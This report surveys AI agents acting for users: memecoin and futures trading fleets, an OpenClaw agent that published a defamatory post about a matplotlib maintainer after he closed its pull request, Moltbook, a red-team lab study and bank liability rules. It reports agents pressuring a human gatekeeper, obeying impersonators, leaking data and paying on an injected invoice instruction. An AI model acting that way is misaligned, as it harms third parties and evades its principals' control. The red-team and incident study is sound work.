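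In the first fleet, 3,505 users each put ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into a vault that only their agent could trade with. For 21 days in February and March 2026, the agents traded 12 memecoins, which are crypto tokens that usually have no business or income behind them. About every five minutes, the software prompted each agent to choose whether to buy, sell or wait. Users could set five sliders and write a strategy, but couldn't choose individual trades. All the agents ran on the same model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

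The median vault ended with 49.2% of its stake, and 16.2% of vaults made a profit. Users as a group lost proportionally much less, withdrawing 92% of all the ether they had deposited. This could be because the largest vaults did well or left much of their ether untraded. Fees were also high, at 2.3% of every trade, which would come to roughly $460,000 on a volume of about $20 million.

The agents often bought or sold the same token at about the same time. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought a token called FEET within one hour. Barton and colleagues also counted 3,878 occasions when at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they read the same market data, and each purchase made the token look more popular to agents that traded later. They may have herded because they reasoned alike, as in some of the simulated markets,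 or because they copied each other through the price.

The group's earlier paper, *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), does not identify a single cause. People also rush into popular memecoins, and the experiment had no comparison group of human traders. As reassurance, the paper reports that 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when agents were both buying and selling the same token, but one sale is enough for a period to count, even if hundreds of agents were buying. The vaults' holdings also became more alike over the 21 days.

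### A second fleet, mostly on paper

The second fleet traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. Between June and August 2026, about 100 agents were active at a time. Most had paper accounts, which traded an imaginary $10,000 at live prices, while six users also traded small sums of real money. The fleet lost money overall, and on 12 July no user was in profit.

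In a four-day comparison, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, against 50% for human retail traders on the same exchange. That gap is uncertain. The agents' figure is based on 353 trades, which would normally give a range of about 36% to 46%. But trades on the same day tend to succeed or fail together, and Barton and colleagues warn that ranges calculated this way are about 2.5 times too narrow. The corrected range would be roughly 28% to 54%, which includes the human result. The human traders also came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful ones. However, the agents' simulated accounts ignored some of the costs that real traders pay, so the agents would probably have done worse with real money.

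The agents' handling of risk is a clearer problem. Leverage means taking a position larger than the money put up as collateral. With leverage of 5, a 1% fall in the price costs the trader 5% of the collateral, and after a fall of nearly 20% the exchange liquidates the position, closing it to stop further losses. A careful trader would usually take less leverage on an asset when its price is volatile. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 positions into six groups by how much the price had been moving, and median leverage was exactly 5 in all six. The liquidation rate was 0.7% in the least volatile group and 4.3% in the most volatile.

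Most of the liquidations, 128 of 205 (62%), came from agents that combined a momentum strategy (buying what has recently gone up) with the maximum setting on the trading-frequency slider. These agents held about 11% of the positions. By those figures, about 18% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with just over 1% for all other agents. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions.

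This doesn't prove that lowering the slider would have saved the others, since users who choose the maximum may also want more risk in other ways. But the warning sign was visible before the agents traded, so a platform could have checked those accounts first.

### Settings, displayed lists and written instructions

Barton and colleagues conclude that the software around the model influenced the agents more than their users' written strategies did. Their best evidence is a list, shown to each agent in the second fleet, of the three assets that had risen most, the three that had fallen most and the three with the most trading. Assets on this list made up 46.5% of the agents' purchases and short sales, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice.

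Popular assets might attract agents even without a list, so the researchers compared the third-largest riser, which the agents saw, with the fourth, which they did not. The two are usually very similar, but the agents chose the third 290 times and the fourth 160 times. Being on the list made agents choose an asset about 1.75 times as often, according to a statistical estimate of the jump at the cut-off. Whoever designs the display can therefore steer a whole fleet of agents towards certain assets without instructing any of them.

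The evidence on sliders is more mixed. In the first fleet, agents with the highest activity setting traded about six times as often as those with the lowest, and insistent written instructions had only a small effect. In the second fleet, written strategies often overrode the frequency slider. When users specified an amount of leverage in writing, the agents followed it closely, so agents that used the same leverage in calm and volatile markets may simply have been doing what their users asked.

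Barton and colleagues explain that in the first fleet the sliders worked by changing the text that the model read, so they were not hard limits either. The comparison between sliders and strategies is therefore partly between two kinds of written instruction, one standardised and tested, the other composed by each user.

Tests before the first launch showed how sensitive the agents were to the way their instructions were written. When the researchers moved the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" from the eighth paragraph of the instructions to the first, the share of agents' explanations that mentioned fees rose from 3% to 74%. In another version, they suggested rough figures for how often an agent should wait at each activity level. The agents treated these figures as targets, and those with the highest activity setting traded less than those in the middle.

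Agents can also keep following written instructions that their users have withdrawn. One agent in the second fleet opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its user had deleted, and was still citing that strategy three weeks later.

The researchers then tried to make the agents more careful by requiring them to state the liquidation distance before each trade. This is how far the price can move against a position before the exchange closes it. It is roughly 1 divided by the leverage, or about 20% at a leverage of 5. The agents stated the distance in only 45% of cases, and their positions were the same size whether they did or not. Barton and colleagues think the requirement failed because the agent's settings had already fixed the leverage. An agent that takes its leverage as given can calculate the distance correctly without changing its position.

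Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation more often than those without one (5.8% compared with 1.2%). Calculating the distance probably didn't cause the difference. Barton and colleagues suggest that agents were more likely to state the distance when they were planning an aggressive trade.

An automatic exit would have worked better. Closing each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the agents' average result by 0.39% per position, mostly by preventing liquidations, though the fleet would still have lost money. The exit also has to be in place from the start, and during one 48-hour period a software fault left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. An exit that suits one agent could still be dangerous if thousands used the same threshold, as the simulated stop-losses showed.

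These results favour controls in the order software over instructions in the prompt for preventing a particular loss. But the evidence comes from one laboratory and from crypto markets with unusual fees and large price swings, and nobody randomly assigned users to hard or written limits. Hard limits also block only specific kinds of loss. In the first fleet, the software rejected any order above the user's maximum size or for a token outside the approved list, and the agents could not withdraw funds. The median vault still lost half its stake, because these rules allowed agents to buy approved tokens just before their prices fell.

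## Case reports from public platforms

The evidence on agents that publish comes mostly from individual cases, because harmful posts and emails are scattered across many websites and inboxes, whereas anyone can count payments on a public blockchain. The best-documented case began with a small change to matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing graphs.

### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

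Matplotlib has about 130 million downloads a month, and volunteer maintainers decide which changes go into it. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes one of them, Scott Shambaugh, who wrote that coding agents had caused a "surge in low quality contributions". The project had therefore adopted a rule that every change needs a person who can show they understand the code.

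In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a request to replace one function with a faster equivalent. Shambaugh saw from its website that it was an AI agent and closed the request, explaining that the task was meant for human contributors. About 30 minutes later, according to the blog DeepakNess, the agent commented on the same page. It linked to a post it had published about Shambaugh's "gatekeeping" and added, "Judge the code, not the coder."

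The agent's post about Shambaugh was 1,100 words long and had his name in the title. Shambaugh described it in his own post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent had gone through his past contributions to accuse him of hypocrisy, and speculated that he felt insecure and threatened. It presented invented details as facts and used personal information it had found online.

The agent later published an apology but left the attack online, and it went on submitting code to other projects.

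The maintainers had set the task aside for beginners. Shambaugh explains in a second post that he had spent longer measuring and describing the improvement than he would have needed to make it, so that a newcomer could learn from doing it. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain depended too much on the machine, and they would not have accepted the change from anyone.

Then the news website Ars Technica published an article about the attack with several quotations that Shambaugh had never written or said. In one, he supposedly warned that false content "can become part of a persistent public record". His site blocks AI tools, and he guesses that a chatbot made up the quotations when it couldn't open the page. Ars Technica retracted the article and admitted that AI had produced the quotations, and the reporter apologised.

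### How much did the operator do?

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh published their statement in his fourth post. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has reprinted the post. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

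The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, to schedule its own work, and to blog often, because reading the blog was easier than answering messages. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator described their part as "five to ten word replies with min supervision", and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional".

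They also supplied SOUL.md, the agent's personality file. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions not to "stand down" when it is right and "Don't be an asshole." Shambaugh finds the file remarkable for being so ordinary, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

He then gave his own odds on three explanations:

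| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence he gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's instruction or approval | 75% | Activity day and night; long posts written too fast for a person, with obvious factual errors; a style unlike the operator's; a personality file that fits the behaviour; an apology and no further attacks |
| The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it | 20% | An anonymous account that nobody can check; no logs beyond GitHub; six days of silence; the ability to message the agent at any time; possible motives such as attention or trolling |
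| A person wrote the attack, or prompted it in a chat, while posing as an agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; a study that he read as showing that people were behind much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

The best evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code. In his third post, also reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh reports that the agent worked continuously for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours after it started. No person types for 59 hours straight, so this activity is strong evidence against the third explanation.

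The public record is much less useful for choosing between the first two explanations, because an operator who sent the agent one short message in the seventh hour would have left the same record. The case for the first explanation therefore depends a good deal on the operator's statement and a file the operator supplied. The agent's blog later showed nearly the same file, but the operator could post there too. One sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", though the context suggests that a "not" is missing.

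Shambaugh's 75% also covers two possibilities. The operator may have written a combative personality file, or the agent may have made the file more combative by editing it. The spelling mistakes suggest a person wrote those parts, but other lines read like a model's writing, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared. Shambaugh asked for earlier versions of the file, which might settle this, but the operator's statement included only one version.

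He argues that the agent's degree of autonomy hardly matters, because it is now easy to attack someone's reputation and hard to trace who did it. That is true for the person attacked, but the degree of autonomy does matter for prevention. A program that held every post until the operator approved it would have stopped an unsupervised agent, but not an operator who wanted the attack published.

### Who bore the cost

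Most of the burden fell on Shambaugh, a third party. He spent hours that day writing a reply. About a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, usually where people had linked directly to its blog. Telling his story publicly also came at a "tremendous cost to his privacy", according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*.

He was also unusually well prepared. He knew how OpenClaw agents worked, had removed his personal information from data brokers' sites and had frozen his credit reports. Someone who mistook the author for an obsessive stranger might have feared for their own safety.

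The operator stayed anonymous and lost an agent they had been running as an experiment. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He asked GitHub not to delete the account because he wanted a public record of what had happened. A victim who needs the evidence may therefore have to leave the harmful material online.

Deleting it would not have removed the copies anyway. In a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), Shambaugh's main worry about the future is that another AI agent might find the attack and not ask him about it or look up the original discussion, as a person probably would. Something similar has already happened to the agent's apology. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, keeps a copy that begins "I crossed a line", but the site's summary describes it as lessons about matplotlib's programming interface, apparently a guess based on the title.

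### Small demands on many volunteers

Agents ordinarily burden volunteers by taking up their time with work to review, although attacks on maintainers get attention too. If agents send a project 30 poor submissions a week and each takes ten minutes to read and reject, the volunteers lose five hours a week, even though no single submission is worth complaining about. The harm is diffuse, and the agents' operators have little reason to notice it.

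Matplotlib's rule could not prevent this, because a maintainer still had to read and close the agent's submission. *Automated public shaming of open source maintainers* estimates from the agent's website that the attack came within four days of the agent's deployment. Beginners also lose out if agents take the tasks that maintainers set aside for them.

Willison, in *12th February 2026*, recalls an earlier case from December 2025, when agents in AI Village, a public experiment, sent well-known open-source developers time-wasting messages as "acts of kindness". He considers the matplotlib attack much worse because its purpose was to pressure someone into accepting code. He also notes that an operator in full control of an agent could easily prompt it to do the same.

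### Moltbook and its human operators

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a discussion site where only AI agents may post. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) reports the latest count, more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. An OpenClaw operator installs a set of instructions, and the agent then fetches more from Moltbook's server on a schedule.

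Posts about machine consciousness, a crustacean-themed religion and hostility to humans made headlines around the world in the site's first weeks. But security researchers found that its database was open to the public, so anyone who found it could post as any agent. They also found that the site's claimed 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure the human share from the timing of posts. An agent that runs on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who prompts it will make the intervals uneven. The measure is the coefficient of variation,

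CoV = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ average interval.

An agent that posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2. One that posts at intervals of 0.5, 1, 14 and 0.5 hours has the same four-hour average but a CoV of about 1.4. Li counts agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. By this test, 15.3% of agents were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

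Shambaugh misreads this study as showing that people posing as agents produced 54% of Moltbook's activity. The study labeled 54% of accounts, not activity, as human-influenced, and counted only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. The human-influenced accounts were about 10% of all accounts in the data. The label also covers real agents whose operators occasionally tell them to post.

The method has deeper problems. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, examined 1.3 million posts from Moltbook's first 40 days. They found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts, yet these were plainly automated. The busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. Its software probably sent posts or comments in bursts and then paused, so irregular timing alone doesn't show that a person was involved. (Li measured only posts, because agents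 may comment in reaction to others, so the two tests are not identical.)

Li's main check uses a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which operators had to log every agent in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, which Li takes as a sign that people were operating them. But Li also found an unusually high share of regular accounts in the first three days, and says this is because they did not need anyone to set them up again. This second explanation conflicts with the first and is hard to reconcile with the forced login.

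The estimate also changes with the sample. When *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied the same cut-off to another group of Moltbook agents, it classed 20.1% as human-influenced. A second test on that group, which looked for signs such as rarely posting overnight, flagged 8.8%. The studies' estimates range from 9% to 55%, and no study could check its labels against agents whose operators' behaviour was known.

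Reading the posts more closely wouldn't show whether an agent was acting autonomously. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see each agent's instructions. An operator could write a hostile personality file and never touch the agent again, and its posts would look autonomous by any test of timing.

### Spam and leaked credentials

Some of the harm on Moltbook is easier to identify than who was behind it. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments in the main sample, almost all of them on a single day. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how people got past the site's checks on agents to post large amounts of spam, as well as prompt injections aimed at the agents that read it. Humans ran these campaigns, using a network of agents to reach other agents.

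Zerhoudi and colleagues also found agents posting email addresses and credentials such as API keys, which let software use an account without a password. Moltbook copied the voting system of human forums, but voting did little to filter out such posts. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received a downvote. Nearly 93% of agents with at least five actions had stopped acting before the last two days of the study. An operator who has forgotten about an agent may never learn that one of its posts contains a key.

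Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked six changes to Moltbook's instructions, which offer some evidence on what can restrain agents. Agents changed their behaviour immediately when the site enforced limits on posting. But they ignored general advice, such as to stay on topic, until it became an explicit step in the checklist they ran at each visit.

### Two weeks in a live laboratory

Researchers who run the agents themselves can see things that outside observers of the matplotlib case and Moltbook could not. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, a private server on the chat service Discord and almost unrestricted control of a virtual machine. Four agents ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

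The paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed strangers, and one gave a stranger a list of 124 emails. Another refused to reveal a social security number but disclosed it when asked for the full email that contained it. One disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret, but the message stayed in the mailbox. Two agents kept a pointless conversation going for at least nine days. Large attachments filled a mail server. A provider's system cut off answers about Chinese politics.

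Other cases involved manipulation. One researcher took control of an agent by changing a display name to match its owner's and opening a new private chat. Another got an agent to express so much guilt that it agreed to leave the server. A third persuaded an agent to follow an online "constitution" that the researcher could edit at any time. In one of the eleven cases, two agents helped each other download a research paper, which was not a failure.

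Two cases resemble the matplotlib attack. In the first, an agent published an account of its early work that named six researchers without their consent. In the second, which took place after the two weeks, a researcher posed as the owner and told an agent to warn everyone about a dangerous man, who was given the name of the villain in the biblical Book of Esther. The agent emailed its whole contact list within minutes, and only a temporary suspension kept it from posting the accusation on Moltbook. The email could have done lasting damage if it had named a real person.

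The researchers had the chat logs, so they could trace each step and identify who had asked for what, but they still sometimes misjudged what they were seeing. Early in the study, two agents seemed stuck in an endless exchange, and their alarmed owner shut one down. The logs later showed that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the exchange going. If people in the same laboratory could mistake a prompted conversation for an autonomous one, outside readers of a blog post are likely to do the same.

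Shapira and colleagues say that they were not trying to estimate how often agents fail, and that people initiated most of the agents' actions. The agents' scheduled tasks often did not run. The study is therefore better evidence about how strangers can misuse an agent than about what agents do when left alone.

### How rare are these cases?

One case shows that an ordinary OpenClaw agent can publish a personal attack, but it is little help in estimating how often this happens, because nobody has published how many agents' submissions maintainers had rejected by mid-February. One attack would mean a rate of 0.1% if the number was 1,000, but 0.0001% if it was a million.

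The laboratory study has the same gap. It reports five attempts that did not go as planned, including one in which an agent refused to spread a fake system alert to other agents. But the researchers did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and several people had failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded.

Some cases are also more likely to become public than others. The AI Incident Database's record of the matplotlib attack, *Incident 1373*, contains six reports, four of them by Shambaugh. He had the time and skill to write them, and the story spread widely. An attack on someone without a blog might never have been recorded. Counting entries in such a database would also reproduce its errors, such as this record's listing of matplotlib, a graph-drawing library, among the AI systems involved.

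Moltbook is unusual because researchers can compare the stories that spread with everything else on the site. Li found anti-human content in 0.43% of posts before the shutdown and 0.06% afterwards. The crustacean religion appeared in 0.51% of posts before the shutdown and 0.18% afterwards. In the larger study by Zerhoudi and colleagues, more than half of the posts received no upvotes.

A similar comparison would be harder for code submissions. GitHub shows which pull requests maintainers have closed, but it doesn't reliably show which ones came from agents. Shambaugh recognised MJ Rathbun as an agent from the description on its website.

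## Who pays when an agent's payment goes wrong: contracts and payment rules

Banks, like GitHub, have difficulty identifying agents, because an agent that logs in with its user's password can look just like the user. In October 2026, CBS News relayed an Axios report that large US banks were nevertheless detecting some unvetted personal agents in customers' accounts. By the end of November, several banks had changed their terms to make customers responsible for what such agents do.

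Payment law may not always let them. The answer depends on what went wrong. Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a child's bicycle for less than $300:

- The agent makes a mistake within its mandate and pays $280 for a bicycle that is too small.
- The agent exceeds its mandate and pays $450.
- A fraudster deceives the agent, which pays $280 to a fake shop.
- A hacker steals the customer's bank login from the agent's provider and transfers $2,000 out of the account.

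### What US law treats as unauthorised

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, cover debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The bank then bears most of the loss.

As an exception, if a consumer gives someone a means of access, such as a card or a password, that person's transfers count as authorised until the consumer tells the bank they no longer are. The official commentary applies this even when the person exceeds what the consumer allowed. If you lend a friend your card to withdraw $20 and the friend withdraws $200, you are liable for the full $200.

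The customer therefore pays for the bicycle that is too small, and probably for the $450 one. *Bankerna* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, says no regulator or court has yet decided whether an AI agent falls under the exception. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which excludes a program, but this probably won't help the customer. If the agent runs on a company's servers, the bank can argue that the customer gave the password to the company. If it runs on the customer's own computer, the bank can argue that the customer made the transfer with a tool.

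If a fraudster tricks the agent into sending money, the customer probably bears the loss, because the customer gave the agent access. If the fraudster tricks the agent into revealing the password and uses it to make the transfer, the customer has a much better claim that the transfer was unauthorised. This difference is odd, because the customer may have lost the same amount in both cases and had no more control in the first than in the second.

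Theft by a hacker is the clearest case for a refund. When a thief uses a stolen card or password, the customer's share is capped at $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning about the theft. If they wait longer, their share is generally

min($500, min($50, *A*) + *B*),

where *A* is what the thief takes before the two-day deadline and *B* is what the thief takes between the deadline and the customer's report. If the hacker takes $2,000 before the deadline and another $100 after it, the customer bears $150 and the bank $1,950. The bank can count *B* only if it shows that a prompt report would have prevented those transfers.

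Another deadline matters more to people who leave an agent to look after their account. Customers have 60 days from when the bank sends a statement to report any unauthorised transfer it shows. If they miss that deadline, they can face unlimited liability for later transfers that a report would have stopped. Being careless with a password does not raise any of these limits.

### Why the type of card matters

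Credit cards fall under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, which caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. The Act also lets the cardholder dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or weren't as agreed, so a customer whose agent paid the fake shop has a good claim. The case of the $450 bicycle is harder, because use by someone with "apparent authority" doesn't count as unauthorised, and an agent holding the card details may well appear to have that authority.

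With a debit card, federal law covers unauthorised transfers and errors such as a wrong amount, but a complaint about undelivered goods usually depends on the card network's chargeback rules. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a November banking conference where panelists pointed out that debit and credit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase.

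Neither kind has an obvious category for an agent that chose badly. The shop that sold the small bicycle charged the right price and delivered what the agent ordered, so a chargeback would move the loss to a merchant that did nothing wrong. The customer's best hope is the shop's returns policy. OpenAI relies on the same arrangement for ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched in November 2026 to let agents pay merchants. Its terms leave delivery and returns to the merchant and preserve existing card protections, according to Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*

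ChatGPT Wallet also requires a person to approve every purchase. This should prevent many unwanted purchases, but a customer who has approved a $450 bicycle will find it hard to argue that the agent had no authority to buy it.

Payment protocols don't fill the gap, since AP2 leaves disputes to others and x402 leaves refunds to the seller.

### The banks' new terms

Banks first tried to keep agents out of customer accounts. On 14 October, Bank of America said it would limit agents' access to deposits until it had worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorises (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). JPMorgan Chase said it would block agents. Citi does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, though its customers can still share read-only account data with certain services.

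A ban doesn't stop an agent that the bank fails to recognise, so the banks also changed their contracts. JPMorgan Chase's new terms of 27 October prohibit third parties from logging in with a customer's credentials. Colliander reports that a customer who gives an outside AI access anyway accepts all the risks and losses, even when the agent does something unintended.

Citi changed its agreement in mid-November. In a notice at the top, Citi (2026) cautions customers against using outside agents and refers to "your responsibility for the actions of third-party AI agents acting on your behalf". Colliander, citing TechCrunch, adds that customers bear the loss even if the AI tool leaks their login details or a hacker breaks into it. PNC revised its terms in the same week, and Citizens emailed its customers a similar message.

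Wells Fargo's terms took effect on 24 November. The bank's summary for customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says an agent's requests "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The clause itself, as quoted in Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026), appears firmer. It treats an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you", with no further check. The customer is also responsible when the agent exceeds its mandate, and Wells Fargo does not commit to checking what that mandate was.

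Much of this already applied when customers gave other people access. The May 2026 version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) made customers responsible for everything done by those they let into their accounts, including transactions "you did not want or intend". The November terms are more unusual in their rules for ending an agent's access. A customer must revoke it in time, keep proof of having done so and show the proof if the bank asks. Under the May agreement, a customer ending a person's access only had to tell the bank and give it a reasonable opportunity to act.

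JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of Use* also state that an outside firm that accesses account data through the bank's website agrees to cover the bank's losses, including those from a breach of the firm's own systems. If courts enforce this, an agent's provider could have to compensate the bank, but the customer would not automatically get a refund.

These contracts show who would bear a loss, but not how many losses there have been. A bank might add such a clause because customers have already lost money, or because its lawyers expect them to. Faisal says Wells Fargo has about 70 million digital customers, but most of them may never have used an agent. Sucharita Kodali, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Wired that most people don't know what agents are.

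### How far the terms can go

According to Colliander, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase both limit their disclaimers to what the law allows. This limit matters because consumers cannot sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A contract can set a customer's liability lower than the legal caps, but not higher.

The new terms may therefore change little for mistakes and overspending, since the exception for people given access probably puts those losses on the customer already. If a hacker steals a password from an agent's provider and uses it, however, Citi's terms should not make a consumer bear more of the loss than the law allows. Citi could reply that the customer gave out the password, but the customer gave it only to the provider. The case would be harder if the hacker took control of the agent and sent payments through it. Small businesses are more exposed than consumers,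 because Regulation E protects only consumers' accounts.

The demand for proof of revocation may go too far too. Under Regulation E, the customer need only tell the bank that a certain person's transfers are no longer authorised. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked in American Banker what happens if a customer can prove that they told the agent to stop but it carries on. If the customer also told the bank, Regulation E appears to make the bank liable for later losses. If they told only the agent, they probably remain liable, so changing the password is safer than telling the agent to stop.

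Few customers are likely to test these points over small sums. Under Wells Fargo's May agreement, most disputes go to binding arbitration and customers waive the right to join a class action. The bank's summary of the November changes doesn't mention a change to either rule.

This leaves much of the work to regulators, who don't need a customer to bring a claim. *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in early December that regulators were examining the banks' liability policies. A day later, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that California was looking into whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. Private lawsuits may follow. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection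 law.

### Deceived agents under UK rules

In the UK, the hardest case is an agent that is tricked into making a payment. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must promptly refund a payment that the customer did not consent to. Someone who is misled into sending money to a fraudster has still consented, so since October 2024 UK banks have also had to reimburse victims of this kind of fraud, known as authorised push payment fraud. The scheme covers bank transfers within the UK by consumers, charities and very small firms. At launch, victims could recover up to £85,000 per claim, less an excess of up to £100, and the sending and receiving banks each paid half.

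*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, describes a hypothetical very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays. For a £900 invoice, the bank should refund the full amount if the payment was unauthorised, and the business should get back at least £800 if it was authorised push payment fraud. The business gets nothing if the payment fits neither category.

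The bank can argue that the payment was authorised, because UK law allows customers to consent to a series of payments in advance. The business can reply that it agreed to pay its suppliers, not someone who hid text in an invoice. RUSI distinguishes between permission to pay known suppliers at verified bank details and a wider permission to choose who gets paid. The rules don't specify which of these a customer grants by setting up an agent.

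The reimbursement scheme may not help either. It requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and the business owner never saw the invoice. The owner could argue that deceiving the agent counts as deceiving the owner, but the rules don't settle this.

After the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, fraudsters copied its website. By June, ChatGPT was recommending some of the copies to shoppers, according to the scam-checking service Ask Silver, cited by RUSI. A shopper who followed one of those links and paid by bank transfer would be an ordinary fraud victim. If an agent had found the site and sent the transfer without asking the shopper, the shopper might not qualify for reimbursement.

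Stolen passwords can also be riskier for British customers than for American ones. In the UK, a customer who fails to protect their login details, either deliberately or through gross negligence, can lose the right to a refund. A bank could argue that giving a password to an unregulated agent is grossly negligent, although UK law gives customers the right to use regulated payment services.

The 2017 Regulations implemented an EU directive, so banks in EU countries have a similar consent rule and face similar uncertainty about agents.

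| What goes wrong | US debit card or bank transfer | US credit card | UK bank transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake within the mandate | Customer pays | Customer pays unless the merchant is also at fault | Customer pays |
| Agent exceeds the mandate | Customer probably pays | Depends on the agent's apparent authority | Depends on what the customer consented to |
| Fraudster deceives the agent into paying | Customer probably pays, unless a debit card chargeback succeeds | Customer can usually dispute the charge if nothing arrives | Unclear |
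| Thief uses stolen login or card details | Bank pays most of it if the customer reports promptly | Issuer or merchant pays most of it | Bank pays most of it unless the customer was grossly negligent |

### What the bank cannot see

Banks argue that they can't judge a dispute over instructions they never saw. According to PYMNTS, the bank knows what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. For the $450 bicycle, the bank might see only a valid login and the payment. If it refunded every customer who blamed an agent, people could blame one whenever they regretted a purchase. A Wells Fargo spokesperson similarly defended the demand for proof of revocation, saying that customers can grant and withdraw an agent's access outside the bank's systems.

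This is a reasonable argument against automatic refunds, but customers can't see everything either. The marketing professor Kacy Kim told Wired that consumers approve goals, not each click.

The bank also lacks information partly because of how the agent gets into the account. When customers hand over their own passwords, the bank can't easily tell the agent's actions from theirs. Wells Fargo already lets customers give another person a separate username and password and limit what that person may do. If a bank offered something similar for agents, it would know when an agent was acting and when the customer had ended its access. It still wouldn't know that the customer wanted a larger bicycle, but it could refuse the $450 payment.

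Banks also have commercial reasons to discourage outside agents. US lenders have told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into higher-yielding products, which would make cheap deposits harder to keep. Several banks are building their own agents, and Colliander notes that Citi's new terms don't cover its own agents. These interests give regulators a reason to ask why the banks chose disclaimers before separate logins, even though the concern about authorisation may still be valid.

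### Proposals for sharing the loss

One proposal is to give everyone better evidence of what the user asked for. AP2's mandates already record limits such as the price, product and merchant. Wagman, a Harvard fellow who also runs an AI company, wants them to include the user's priorities and when the agent must ask first. In Wagman's example, an agent planning a family holiday stays within the $5,000 budget but books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. If the mandate had included "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", the family could show that the agent broke it.

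A detailed mandate would help most when an agent exceeds its instructions. It would help less when the agent follows its instructions but still makes a mistake, because users can't list every preference in advance. A family that forgets to mention the beach would still have no proof. A more detailed mandate also reveals more about the user, so Wagman wants the parties to be able to verify the relevant limits without seeing all the user's private instructions.

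Deciding who should pay takes more than evidence. Wagman suggests putting the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose an agent confuses the dates on one trip in 200, and each mistake costs $800 on average. The expected loss is $4 per trip. If the provider could prevent nearly all of these mistakes by rechecking the dates for 50 cents per trip, it makes sense for the provider to bear the loss. If most of the mistakes happen because users type the wrong dates, it makes more sense for users to bear it.

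The card industry used a similar rule when it introduced chip cards. Whichever party had not adopted the technology bore certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave merchants and banks a strong reason to upgrade. A rule like this for agents could put the loss on a provider that didn't supply a verifiable mandate, or on a bank that received one and failed to check it. The industry would first have to agree on what a proper check is.

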